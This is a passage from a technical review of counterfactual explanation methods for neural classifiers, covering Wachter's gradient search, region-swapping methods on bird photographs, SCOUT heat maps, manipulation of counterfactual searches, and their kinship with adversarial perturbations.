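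| Plain L2, race limited to 0 or 1 | 1.5, 38.4, 0 | −1.6, 45.9, 0 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 | 4.8, 29.4, 0 | 8.4, 20.6, 0 |
| Weighted L1, race limited to 0 or 1 | 3.1, 34.0, 0 | 3.7, 32.4, 0 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 | 2.4, 35.8, 0 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 |

With plain L2, all five counterfactuals have an impossible value for race. Wachter and colleagues removed these values by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and keeping the closer result. But the GPAs then became absurd, including −1.6 and 8.4, because one point of GPA affects the prediction much more than one point in the exam, and plain L2 penalises both changes equally. When they adjusted for each feature's standard deviation, no GPA changed by more than 0.2. With weighted L1, no GPA changed at all, and the explanation for student 1 fits in one sentence: with an exam score of 34.0, the predicted grade would have been average.

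Student 2's result under plain L2 looks like an error. Before race was restricted to 0 or 1, the search had reached the target with a race of 0.9 and almost no other change, at a Euclidean distance of 0.93. Fixing race at 1 should have required only slightly different values elsewhere. The published answer instead keeps race at 0 and moves the GPA to −1.6, a distance of 5.7. Either the search with race fixed at 1 failed or the selection went wrong, and the student could not tell this from the answer alone.

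The weighted L1 results change race for both Black students and for none of the white students, although the same network made all five predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depends on race, but one that doesn't is not evidence that race was irrelevant. A sparse explanation is easy to read because it leaves out other features that could also have changed the output.

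The diabetes experiment used a similar network to estimate the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage from eight variables. Wachter and colleagues searched for changes that would bring the risk score to 0.5, again using weighted L1 and keeping every variable within the range of the training data. One woman's score would be 0.5 if her serum insulin level were 154.3. Another woman would need changes to both insulin and plasma glucose. These counterfactuals are short and readable, but the search treats the variables as independent, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. It may therefore propose an insulin level that a woman with her other measurements could not have.

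Weighted L1 doesn't always give sparse results in practice. Jung, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks*, applied several methods to 1,000 cases from HELOC, a dataset of credit applications. Wachter's method changed 16.25 features on average, and their own changed 1.05. In one application they print in full, Wachter's method changed eight of 22 features, seven of them by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is likely because the exact minimum under L1 is sparse, but a gradient optimiser oscillates around it and leaves small nonzero changes.

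The comparison may still be unfair to Wachter's method. Its average Euclidean change was 4.52, close to the maximum of about 4.7 for two inputs with 22 features between 0 and 1, which suggests the search was badly tuned. Growing Spheres provides a more useful contrast in the same data. It uses no gradients and samples points further and further from the input until the class changes. On average, it changed 9.37 features and moved the input a Euclidean distance of only 0.18, while Jung and colleagues' one-feature changes averaged 0.39. As in the two-feature model, which change is smallest depends on the measure.

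### How a distant target can stall the search

The two-feature model is linear, so its slope is the same everywhere. Suppose instead that the output is the probability of the target class in a classifier with two classes, f = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the target's logit minus the other class's. The desired output is 1. At z = −10, f is 0.000045. The squared penalty (f − 1)² then changes with z at a rate of

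2(f − 1) · f(1 − f) ≈ −0.00009

The factor f makes this tiny, just as the factor p_t shrank the gradient of the target's probability. Cross-entropy, the penalty −log f used to train most classifiers, has a slope of f − 1, which is about −1 when f is near 0.

Adam rescales its steps, so a small gradient alone wouldn't stop it, but the gradient must also outweigh the pull of the distance term. Under L1, that pull is the same for a tiny change as for a large one. Suppose a single feature has a MAD of 1 and raises z by 1 per unit. For a small move away from x, each unit adds 1 to the distance term and cuts the prediction term by 0.00009λ, so the move lowers the total only if λ is above about 11,000. If λ starts at 1 and doubles after each failure, it must double fourteen times before the search leaves x. The threshold is roughly e^|z|/2, rising from about 76 at z = −5 to about 243 million at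 z = −20.

A good solution may exist at a much lower λ. With λ = 20, the objective is 20 at x, and moving 12 units lowers it to about 12.3. But a search that starts at x doesn't get there, because the first steps raise the objective. Wachter and colleagues use random starting points to avoid this kind of local minimum.

The large λ needed to start the search also makes it overshoot the decision boundary. At λ = 16,384, the first value above the threshold when λ is doubled repeatedly, the distance term has little effect. The search settles at z ≈ 5.2, where the target class has a probability of 99.4%. It has moved 15.2 units, although 10 would have reached the boundary. With cross-entropy, λ = 2 is enough to start the search, and it stops exactly at the boundary. The choice of penalty therefore puts one counterfactual about 1.5 times as far from the input as the other, even though it has nothing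 to do with the classifier's decision. Asking for a probability of 0.5 instead of 1 prevents the overshoot but doubles the λ needed to start the search.

In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) report that searches using Adam sometimes got stuck at the original input, where they started, particularly with Wachter's objective. The searches began with λ = 1 and doubled λ whenever 1,000 steps failed to reach the target. Switching to gradient descent with momentum, in which each step includes part of the previous one, got the search moving. The pull of the L1 term at the start may explain why Adam got stuck.

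With more than two classes, the search can also run into flat regions. In a two-class problem, the target's probability rises as the input approaches the boundary. With ten classes, an image of a 7 being changed into a 3 may first turn into a 9. The classifier then gives 9 a high probability, and the probability of 3 may be as small as before. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *LeapFactual* that counterfactuals far from the original input can require such detours, which make vanishing gradients worse. They say this is why most search methods handle only two classes or split the problem into pairs of classes.

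Cao and colleagues searched for counterfactuals of handwritten digits by adjusting a short list of numbers that an image generator turns into a picture. The search followed gradients through both the generator and the classifier. The classifier assigned 82.8% of the results to the target class, compared with 98.7% for their own method, which doesn't follow the classifier's gradient. They say vanishing gradients stopped some searches before they reached the target.

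That diagnosis is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Cao and colleagues fixed the weight of the distance term at 0.0006, whereas Wachter's procedure keeps adjusting its relative weight until the search succeeds, which might have prevented some of the failures. The search also changed the digits more than Cao and colleagues' method did on all six measures of shape, including stroke thickness and slant. We would expect smaller changes if its only problem were stopping early.

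The generator may have been part of the problem. When Cao and colleagues built it with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and so have no slope there, the counterfactuals came out unchanged, so they kept the variant they were already using, which has a slope of 0.2 for negative inputs. A user may therefore learn nothing about the classifier from a failed search through a generator.

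### Easy and hard pairs of digits

If distance makes searches fail, searches should work better between similar digits than between dissimilar ones. Jung and colleagues tested both kinds of pairs on a network that classified 98.4% of test digits correctly. In some pairs the target resembled the original, such as 7 to 9, 5 to 8 and 1 to 7. In others they considered the target more difficult, such as 1 to 5, 8 to 2 and 7 to 3. They compared their own method with Wachter's and two others.

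Of the ten cases shown, all the methods gave a sensible picture when changing 7 to 9, 4 to 9, 5 to 8, 1 to 5 and 1 to 7. Only the paper's own method did so for 8 to 3, 8 to 2, 7 to 3, 5 to 3 and 9 to 8. These results match the expected difficulty only loosely. All the methods succeeded on 1 to 5, which was on the difficult list, but the other methods failed on 8 to 3, although erasing the left side of an 8 leaves something close to a 3. Ten cases are also too few to establish a trend.

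The failures also differ from those that Cao and colleagues describe. In the five difficult cases, Wachter's method did reach the target class, but the image still looked like the original digit, which makes the changes adversarial perturbations. The gradient hadn't vanished, and the search had found a short path across the decision boundary, so the input was far from the target class only in appearance.

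To find out what was wrong with such pictures, Jung and colleagues collected 100 failures of CEM, another method that raises the target's score while limiting the change. The network classified all 100 as the target digit, 0, but generally gave them higher logits for the digits 1 to 9 than it gave 100 real training images classified as 0.

Their own method therefore aims at the whole pattern. It works like this:

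1. Rank blocks of 4 by 4 pixels by the size of the gradient of the target's score at the original image.
2. Allow the highest-ranked block to change, and adjust its pixels so that the logits approach their average over 100 training images of the target class. Penalties keep the result smooth and close to the original.
3. If the target's probability is still below 0.9, allow the next block to change as well, and repeat.

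When Jung and colleagues changed the second step's goal to a higher target probability, the digits again looked like the originals. They also tested the method on text. To make the review sentence "It could be one of the best movies of the year" negative, the full method replaced "best" with "mediocre", while the version without the logit pattern chose "Feroz", an actor's name.

This is good evidence that a search needs a better goal than a high probability for the target class. But matching the average logits of training images pushes the result towards a typical member of the class, which may lie well beyond the nearest point where the decision changes. With the distance penalty switched off, the procedure even produced recognisable digits from a black image. The method also still depends heavily on the gradient at the original image, which determines where the image may be changed. If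 that gradient is misleading, the method uses more blocks than necessary, and the extra blocks become part of the explanation.

### Dependence on the starting point

The returned counterfactual can also depend on where the search begins. Slack and colleagues built networks that exploit this dependence. They study recourse, the changes a person would have to make to get a favourable decision, and measure its difficulty as the distance from the person's data to the counterfactual. In one of their examples, a man applies for a loan, and the search returns a distant counterfactual. Changing his age by half a year before the search starts leads to a much closer one.

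They imagine a company that wants to favour one group without an auditor noticing. The company trains a network together with a small vector δ. The aim is for searches that start at a person's original data x to end about equally far away for both groups, while searches that start at x + δ for members of the favoured group end close to x. The training also pushes the network to give x + δ a favourable decision, so a small region of the target class forms near x. A search that starts at x follows the slope to a different region, further away.

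On a dataset about violent crime in American communities, with 99 features, the average distance to the counterfactual found by Wachter's method for the favoured group was 35.31 from x and 1.76 from x + δ, a factor of 20.1. For three other search methods, the factor was between 2.3 and 4.5. On a German credit dataset with seven adjustable features, it was between 1.8 and 2.2 for all four methods. The network attacked through Wachter's method was 80.9% accurate on the crime data, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary network, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack. Every counterfactual in these figures leads to a favourable decision, but the suggestion that it is the closest one is false.

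Ordinary networks, trained without the special procedure, were much less vulnerable to δ. Adding it raised the average cost under Wachter's method on the crime data from 19.11 to 21.39. The clearest reduction was on the credit data, where the cost under one of the other methods fell from 17.25 to 11.77. However, Slack and colleagues designed δ for the manipulated networks, and a vector designed for an ordinary network might lower the cost further. Their attack also became stronger with more features and larger networks. This is a reason to worry about images, which have far more inputs, but the experiments used only tabular data.

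Restarting from random points, as Wachter and colleagues advise, offers some protection against manipulation. When Slack and colleagues trained manipulated networks to mislead searches with a random start, the factor for Wachter's method on the crime data dropped to 4.3. Adding random noise to the original input before the search lowered it to 1.2, but the network's accuracy was then only 75.3%. Starting at the average of the favourably classified cases hardly helped, with a factor of 16.9. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) reports that attributions, which heat maps display, are vulnerable too.

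### Many gradients in place of one

A search of this kind relies on gradients as much as a heat map does, but a run of 1,000 steps uses 1,000 of them, each computed at a new point. Each step therefore adjusts to changes in the slope, which lets the search handle the curvature that made the tangent fail in Wachter and colleagues' one-variable example. The search is less effective against saturation, because if it begins where the output is flat, it may never leave that region.

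Once the search has produced an x′, its validity no longer depends on the gradients used to find it, because running the classifier on x′ shows whether it belongs to the target class. No comparable check exists for a heat map. However, x′ may not be the nearest such input, so the features it changes may not be the ones that mattered most. That still depends on the path the search took, and therefore on the distance function, the penalty, the values of λ and the starting point.

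## Replacing regions of one image with regions of another

A search that may give every pixel any value can reach the target class without showing anything a person would recognise. Goyal and colleagues expected this problem when they designed the method behind the auklet and cormorant example, so they take all new material from a distractor image, a real photograph that the network already assigns to the target class. The explanation is a pair of regions, one in the query image and one in the distractor image. It means that if the first region looked like the second, the network would choose the target class.

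### The minimum-edit problem

The method splits the network into two parts. The first part, f, consists of the convolutional layers and turns an image into a grid of cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers, called features, that describe what the network has detected around that location. The second part, g, computes a log-probability for every class from the grid. Splitting VGG-16 after its last convolutional stage gives a 7 by 7 grid with 512 features in each cell.

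Let I be the query image and I′ the distractor image. An edit overwrites one cell of f(I) with one cell of f(I′), which may come from a different position in the grid. Any set of edits then has the form

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here a is a list of 49 zeros and ones, one for each cell, and ∘ multiplies all the numbers in a cell by that cell's entry in a. The distractor's features replace the query's in each cell where the entry is 1, and the query's features stay where it is 0. P is a permutation matrix that rearranges the distractor's cells, so a beak at the top left of the distractor can replace a beak in the middle of the query.

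The minimum-edit problem is to find the a and P that make g prefer the target class with the fewest ones in a. As in Wachter's objective, the aim is the smallest change that reaches the target class, but here the distance is the number of replaced cells. A solution always exists, because replacing all 49 cells in place gives exactly the distractor's grid.

### Searching for the edits

Finding the smallest set of edits by checking every possibility would take far too long. An edit can pair any of 49 query cells with any of 49 distractor cells, so there are 2,401 single edits, about 2.8 million sets of two and 2.0 billion sets of three. Goyal and colleagues therefore search greedily. They try all 2,401 single edits, keep the one that gives the target class the highest log-probability, and repeat from the edited grid until the target class overtakes the predicted one. Seven edits take at most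 16,807 evaluations with this method, compared with about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ for checking every set of seven.

Each evaluation needs only g, because f has to process each photograph just once. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) report in *Making Heads or Tails* that, in VGG-16, f takes 15.4 billion multiply-add operations and g takes 0.12 billion. Finding the first edit therefore takes about as much computation as classifying twenty pictures.

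The exhaustive search uses no gradients. Each trial replaces a whole cell and records the result, so the search doesn't stall when the output is flat around the query image, as a gradient search can.

The greedy search can miss the smallest set of edits. Suppose the gap between the two logits is −5 and the cormorant's beak fills two cells. Either half of the beak alone raises the gap by 1, but both together raise it by 6. Single cells from the throat, the breast and the wing each raise it by 2. The greedy search picks those three cells and reaches +1 after three edits. The two halves of the beak would have reached +1 in two edits, but the explanation shown to the user omits them.

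The greedy search is also not guaranteed to succeed. It may put the distractor's cells in the wrong places, and an image with 49 misplaced cells may not be classified as the target class. Chowdhury and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that methods of this kind frequently fail to converge.

For larger grids, Goyal and colleagues replace the exhaustive search for each edit with gradient descent. They let a be 49 positive weights that add up to one, and do the same for each row of P. A softmax produces these weights from unrestricted numbers, which gradient descent can adjust. A blend of several distractor cells can now partly replace a cell, so an extra penalty pushes the weights back towards zero and one. On bird photographs, this relaxation found the same edit as the exhaustive search in 79.98% of cases, and the target class's probability averaged 92% of the best possible value. Gradient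 search probably does well here because it only has to choose among 2,401 real replacements and can't invent new features.

### How many edits, and where

Goyal and colleagues first tested the method on artificial pictures where they knew the right answer. Each picture had nine squares, one of which contained a circle, a square or a triangle, and the shape determined the class. The method found the right place in both pictures every time. They then tested it on handwritten digits, Sanskrit characters and photographs of 200 bird species. For the birds, they chose as the target class either a random species or the one with the most similar annotated attributes, such as wing colour.

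| Images | Grid | Accuracy of the network | Average number of edits | Share of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 × 4 | 98.4% | 2.67 | 17% |
| Sanskrit characters | 4 × 4 | 66.8% | 1.46 | 9% |
| Birds, similar target class | 7 × 7 | 79.4% | 5.3 | 11% |
| Birds, random target class | 7 × 7 | 79.4% | 7.4 | 15% |

The two rows for birds are a rare direct measurement of how distance from the target class affects a counterfactual. Both use the same network and grid, and a random target class needs about 40% more edits than a similar one. The rows for different datasets are harder to compare. Sanskrit characters needed the fewest edits, perhaps because that network was wrong a third of the time and so its predictions were less confident and easier to change.

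The number of edits depends on where the network is split, just as the results of Wachter's search depended on the distance function. Vandenhende and colleagues, who later extended the method, found that splitting ResNet-50, a deeper network, slightly earlier reduced the average for their own version from 8.0 edits to 3.2. That difference is larger than the one between random and similar species. The counts are also upper limits on the true minimum, and the greedy search may overshoot it by more when many edits are needed. The direction of the result is believable, but the 40% figure is specific to this network and this search.

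Goyal and colleagues also checked whether the first edit depends on the choice of distractor image. It fell on the same cell of the query image 78% of the time when the distractors were different photographs of the same target species, and 42% of the time when they showed different target species. They conclude that the explanation depends on the target class but not much on the particular photograph.

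Still, 42% is a lot of overlap for answers to different questions, possibly because an edit can work by removing evidence for the predicted class. When auklet has nearly all the probability, the log-probability of cormorant is close to the cormorant's logit minus the auklet's. An edit that lowers the auklet's logit by 3 therefore scores as well as one that raises the cormorant's logit by 3. If the beak is the best evidence for auklet, covering it raises the probability of every other species, and the same cell scores highest whatever the target. The user would still read that the bird needs a beak like the cormorant's. Replacing the cell with something neutral would distinguish removing evidence for auklet from adding evidence for cormorant, but Goyal and colleagues don't report such a test.

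The bird photographs come with annotated keypoints, which are points marking parts such as the crown, the beak and the wings. The chosen regions lay on the bird 97% of the time. Over all edits, they were near a keypoint 75% of the time in the query image and 80% in the distractor image. But the two regions contained the same keypoint only 20% of the time. In one failure shown in the paper, the distractor bird's long legs replace the query bird's head.

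Part of the mismatch comes from how matches are measured. Vandenhende and colleagues point out that a wing may spread over two cells while its keypoint lies in one, so swapping the other cell counts as a miss. When they ran Goyal's method on VGG-16, the first edit matched keypoints 17.2% of the time and all edits together 8.3%, so later edits must match less often than first ones. Since a distant target class needs more edits, its explanation probably contains more pairs of regions that make no sense as a comparison of parts.

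When the pairs do match, they can be informative, even about the network's errors. The network mistook one red-winged blackbird for a bronzed cowbird. When the correct species was the target class, the method copied a red wing spot from another photograph. The bird's own spot was hard to see in the query image, which probably explains the mistake.

### Whether the method is "faithful by design"

Goyal and colleagues call their explanations "faithful by design" because they come directly from the network being explained, not from a second model trained to write explanations. Vandenhende and colleagues repeat the claim for this whole family of methods. The claim is true of the edited grid's classification, since g itself assigns the grid to the target class. It is weaker for the box the user sees on the photograph and the changed bird the user imagines.

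The box marks a cell's position, but the cell's features depend on a larger area, called its receptive field. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers a square 32 pixels wide. According to Vandenhende and colleagues, the receptive field is 212 pixels wide in VGG-16 and 299 pixels wide in ResNet-50. The features of a cell in the middle of the VGG-16 grid can therefore depend on about 90% of the picture, although the cell's square covers only 2%. Copying the cell over the cormorant's beak may also copy information about the head, the neck and the water behind them.

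These widths are theoretical limits, and the centre of the field usually matters most. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) used real images to estimate how large an area actually influences a unit. In the deepest layer measured, the average was about 70 pixels for both networks tested. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) compared image patches with similar features and found that they resembled each other mainly at their centres, even though the receptive fields were large. A box around the centre was therefore a reasonable simplification for the networks of that time.

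In deeper networks, a cell's features correspond less closely to the part of the picture at the cell's position. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, took one cell of a 7 by 7 grid at a time, changed the picture in small steps to bring that cell's features to zero, and looked at which pixels had changed. In ResNet101, on a photograph of a bear, some cells depended on a small area such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In deep face-recognition networks, cells at the top of the grid depended on the centre of the face. Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarging a coarse grid to the size of the picture, as Grad-CAM does, can mislead. The same objection applies to drawing a box around a swapped cell. Their evidence here is a few example pictures, and the changes come from a technique first built for adversarial attacks. The changes show where a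 slight alteration can bring a cell's features to zero, which may not be exactly where those features came from.

Because receptive fields overlap, there may also be no photograph that f would turn into the mixed grid. If someone gave the auklet a cormorant's beak in the photograph itself, the new pixels would alter every cell whose receptive field includes them. In VGG-16, new pixels in the central square can in principle affect all 49 cells. An edit to the grid changes only one cell, so its neighbours still contain traces of the old beak. The method never constructs the picture I* implied by the notation f(I*).

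Goyal and colleagues print composite pictures, made by pasting one region over the other, but state that these are only a visualisation. They count an explanation as successful when g assigns the mixed grid to the target class. Checking validity as one can for an optimised counterfactual would require running f and g on the composite, and they report no results for that. The experiment with artificial shapes avoids most of these difficulties because its network had only one convolutional layer and one cell for each square, so its perfect score is weak evidence about VGG-16.

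An advantage of the search over a gradient at the query image is that it tests how a large change affects the decision. The result is true of g, but it is only a plausible guess about the whole network.

### Matching parts and several distractor images

Vandenhende and colleagues wanted each edit to exchange the same part, a beak for a beak. The network doesn't label parts, so they use a second model that turns each cell into a list of features of its own. They chose one trained without labels, because such models tend to give similar features to similar parts. Let uᵢ be the second model's features for query cell i and vⱼ those for distractor cell j. The estimated probability that the two cells show the same part is

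m(i, j) = e^(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(uᵢ·vₖ/τ)

where the sum covers all the distractor's cells and τ = 0.1 makes the best matches stand out. The search then picks the edit with the highest value of

log p_t + 0.4 log m(i, j)

where p_t is the target class's probability after the edit. Suppose one pair of cells has a matching probability of 0.5 and another has 0.01. The second pair can only win if it makes the target class at least 50^0.4, or about 4.8, times as probable as the first pair does. Mismatched pairs are still possible, but they need a much larger effect.

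The classifier's own features were poor at matching parts, because a bird classifier learns to tell different beaks apart rather than group them. When Vandenhende and colleagues used these features, only 10.1% of edits matched keypoints. The model trained without labels reached 22.0%. Even a detector trained on the annotated parts reached only 22.2%, which confirms that the measure is strict.

Their other change lets the search take cells from several photographs of the target species, because a single photograph may hide the important part or show it from the wrong side. More photographs mean many more pairs to test, so the method first discards the 90% of pairs that match least well. The table gives the results for VGG-16 on the bird photographs, over all edits.

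| Method | Near a keypoint | Same keypoint | Edits | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With matching | 52.1% | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several distractor images | 65.6% | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both | 69.2% | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both, after discarding poor matches | 68.5% | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

Matching on its own raises the average number of edits from 5.5 to 6.8, because the smallest set of edits the greedy search can find often swaps mismatched parts. Forbidding mismatches altogether, by allowing swaps only within groups of similar cells, raises the average to 9.3. Vandenhende and colleagues argue that their explanations remain faithful because the second model has no influence on the classifier's predictions. This keeps the explanations valid, but the second model still influences which of many possible edits the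 user sees. Someone looking for faults in the network would want to know if swapping a head for a pair of legs changes its decision.

Using several distractor images reduces the number of edits because there are more cells to choose from. It also makes the mixed grid even less like a real photograph, since its cells may come from several birds in different poses and light. On photographs of dogs, the full method matched only 16.4% of keypoints, up from 3.7%, and needed slightly more edits than Goyal's (6.6 against 6.3).

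A matched pair can still be useless if both cells show leaves or water. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, restrict the search to the animal. Their method works as follows:

1. Compute a gradient-based heat map for the predicted class on the query image, using LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM.
2. Outline the animal in each photograph with Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that separates objects from their background, and set the heat map to zero outside the outline.
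3. Rank the query's remaining cells by their heat-map values and keep the highest ones, until they hold half of the total weight.
4. Pair these cells with cells on the animal in up to 20 distractor images, keep the most similar pairs, and make edits until the class changes.

The gains over Vandenhende's method are small. On the bird photographs with VGG-16, the share of edits near a keypoint rose from 68.5% to 70.3%, the share with the same keypoint rose from 35.3% to 36.5%, and the number of edits fell from 3.9 to 3.8. With ResNet-50, the share with the same keypoint fell slightly, from 30.2% to 29.1%, and for the first edit alone it fell from 36.1% to 29.4%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the most important regions of two different species are often different parts.

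Even the gains should be read with some caution, because Zhang and colleagues gave Segment Anything the dataset's keypoints as hints for outlining the animals, and then scored the results by how often edits fell near keypoints. The method also discards any evidence that the network takes from the background, so if a network recognises cormorants partly by the sea, the explanation would leave the sea out.

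The third step reintroduces the gradient at the query image. This gradient is for the predicted class, so it doesn't depend on the target class. If it is misleading, the search never tries the cells that matter. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the heat map limits the search to fewer cells. When they kept the cells holding half of the total weight, they found counterfactuals for all 4,407 query images. With 40% of the weight they found them for 4,026 images, and with 10% for only 2,413. So for 45% of the images, the few cells that the heat map ranked highest were not enough to reach the target class. The similarity filter was off in this test, so it can't have caused these failures. This is one of the few direct checks of a gradient map against real changes of decision, and it suggests that the map finds some relevant cells but ranks them too crudely to replace the search.

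### SCOUT: paired regions without a search

Wang and Vasconcelos produce the same kind of output as Goyal and colleagues, a region in each photograph, from heat maps alone. For the query image, their method, SCOUT, computes three maps on the network's feature grid. One scores each cell's importance for the predicted class and another its importance for the target class. The third shows which cells make the network confident. Each score is the dot product of the cell's features with the gradient of the relevant output. SCOUT then multiplies the maps cell by cell:

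D = A(predicted) · [max A(target) − A(target)] · A(confidence)

The bracket subtracts each cell's target score from the highest target score, so D is large only where a cell supports the predicted class, doesn't support the target class and makes the network confident. Suppose the auklet's crown scores 0.8 for auklet, 0.7 for cormorant and 0.5 for confidence, and the highest cormorant score anywhere is 0.9. Then D = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08. A beak with scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9 gets 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.43. The crown is stronger evidence for auklet, but the beak better distinguishes auklet from cormorant.

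SCOUT repeats the calculation on the distractor image with the classes reversed, which marks what the cormorant has and the auklet lacks. It then thresholds both maps to get regions. Unlike the contrastive heat maps of AlRegib and Prabhushankar, the result also shows what the target class has instead. SCOUT never swaps the two regions or runs the network on a changed input. Wang and Vasconcelos call the result a counterfactual explanation, but swapping the regions might not change the decision.

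The confidence map may also contribute less than it seems to. Wang and Vasconcelos offer three confidence scores, one of which is the largest class probability, that of the predicted class. If the first map also starts from this probability, as in the printed formula, and uses the same layer, the two maps are identical. Multiplying them sharpens the peaks but adds no information. A score from a separate network, trained to predict which pictures are hard, gave the best results in their comparison with ordinary heat maps.

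In that comparison, SCOUT's maps for the query image located the differences between species better than an ordinary heat map for the predicted class. The advantage was larger for similar species than for randomly chosen ones, because the maps of similar species overlap more. This suggests that ignoring the target class makes a heat map worse at locating these differences, especially when the target class is close to the predicted one.

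### Conflicting results for SCOUT

Wang and Vasconcelos compared SCOUT with Goyal's search, using annotated attributes to determine which parts distinguish each pair of species. If two species usually have different beak colours, for instance, the beak counts as a correct answer for that pair. Precision is the share of the annotated parts inside a marked region that are correct answers. Part overlap measures how far the regions in the two photographs contain the same parts. They picked random target classes from all the other species to imitate a beginner's questions. They also used the predictions of a smaller, weaker network as similar target classes, to imitate an expert's questions.

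| Network and target class | Precision, Goyal and colleagues | Precision, SCOUT | Part overlap, Goyal and colleagues | Part overlap, SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, random | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| VGG-16, similar | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-50, random | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, similar | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

SCOUT has the higher precision in every row and is much faster. With VGG-16 it handled 26.5 images per second, while the exhaustive search managed 0.02. (The grid had 14 by 14 cells in this experiment, which makes 38,416 pairs for a single edit.)

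SCOUT's lead is at least as large for random species as for similar ones, whereas it should be smaller if gradients became less useful as the target class moved away. With VGG-16 the lead is 0.08 for both, and with ResNet-50 it is 0.04 for random species and 0.03 for similar ones. Both methods score better for random species, presumably because two unrelated birds differ almost everywhere, so nearly any part is a correct answer.

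This also makes the scores for random species less impressive. Wang and Vasconcelos took all combinations of a part and two species, and counted the 80% with the largest attribute differences as correct. A method that picked parts at random should therefore have a precision of roughly 0.8. Goyal's 0.76 and SCOUT's 0.84 are both close to that, so the first row is weak evidence about either method. The rows for similar species are a better test, since fewer parts differ and random picks should score lower.

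Vandenhende and colleagues got less favourable results for SCOUT. They reduced its heat maps to regions the size of one cell and compared them with the first edit of Goyal's search. For the target class, they chose the species that the network most often confused with the query's. With VGG-16 on the same collection of birds, the two methods performed about equally. SCOUT's regions were near a keypoint 68.1% of the time and matched keypoints 18.1% of the time, against 67.8% and 17.2% for Goyal's. With ResNet-50, SCOUT scored 43.0% and 4.4%, against 61.4% and 11.5% for Goyal's method. SCOUT also did worse with ResNet-50 on a larger collection of birds and on dogs. Zhang and colleagues reported the same figures for SCOUT in 2025, so their table is probably not independent confirmation.

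The two papers measure different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Wang and Vasconcelos's precision counts only parts that differ between the species and, if it is calculated as a share of the parts found, ignores regions without any annotated part. The keypoint measure counts any part and penalises regions that contain none. A method that often marks the background, but picks distinguishing parts when it marks the bird, could therefore have high precision and do badly on the keypoint measure. Reducing a broad heat map to a single cell may also put SCOUT at a disadvantage. Wang and Vasconcelos found that SCOUT's part overlap can rise to 0.5 when the regions cover 10% of the picture with VGG-16, or 20% with ResNet-50, though larger regions are bound to share more parts.

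Both evaluations measure how well the marked regions agree with parts that people have annotated, not whether the network relies on those parts. If a network told two gulls apart by the colour of the sky, the most faithful explanation would mark the sky and score zero on both measures. Goyal's method provides some evidence that the network relies on the regions it finds, since its search continues until g predicts the target class. Vandenhende and colleagues report no number of edits for SCOUT, because it makes none. One could exchange SCOUT's paired regions in the feature grid, in order of their scores, and count the exchanges needed to change the predicted class. The gradient-based regions could then be compared directly with the searched ones, separately for near and distant target classes.

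## Why the nearest counterfactual is often an adversarial perturbation

In digit experiments by Jung and colleagues, Wachter's method turned an 8 into a "3" that still looked like an 8. Wachter and colleagues themselves describe an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". Under a suitable distance function, the smallest change that alters a picture's class also gives the closest possible world in which the class is different.

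The formulas are nearly the same too. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare Wachter's search with a well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner:

Counterfactual: minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Attack: minimise c·ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′)

In the attack, ℓ is the amount by which the highest logit exceeds the target's logit, and c replaces λ. The attack also keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The main difference is that ℓ drops to zero once the target class has the highest logit, so the attack avoids the overshoot that the squared penalty can cause. This makes it, if anything, the better way to find the nearest counterfactual.

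Another attack, DeepFool, approximates the network as linear around the current input x, takes the shortest step to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats this until the class changes. If g is the gap between the two logits, each step is −g(x)∇g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖². In the earlier two-feature model, a single step reaches the same point as Wachter's search under Euclidean distance.

### Small changes that add up

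Pictures are especially vulnerable because they consist of so many numbers. Take a linear score over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour picture, and suppose that the absolute values of its weights average 0.01. One grey level is 1/255 of the brightness scale, which is too little to see. If every value changes by one grey level in whichever direction raises the score, the total change is

150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

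That is enough to change a gap of −5 to +0.9. The classifier gave the original picture a probability of being an auklet 148 times as high as its probability of being a cormorant, yet it would classify the changed picture as a cormorant, with no visible difference between the two. The original picture looks far from the target class and has a low probability of belonging to it, but it is close to the boundary.

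Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each value goes up or down by one grey level at random, most of the contributions cancel, and with weights of equal size the score typically moves by about 0.015. The coordinated change is 388 times as effective, a factor equal to the square root of the number of values, 150,528. For a credit application with 22 features, the factor would be only 4.7. An image classifier can therefore be robust to random noise and still have a decision boundary very close to every image.

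According to Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2015 that real networks, although not linear, are linear enough for this to cause adversarial perturbations. Tanay and Griffin replied in 2016 that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for these perturbations, and attributed them to the angle at which the decision boundary meets the data.

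### The shortest way to the boundary leaves the data

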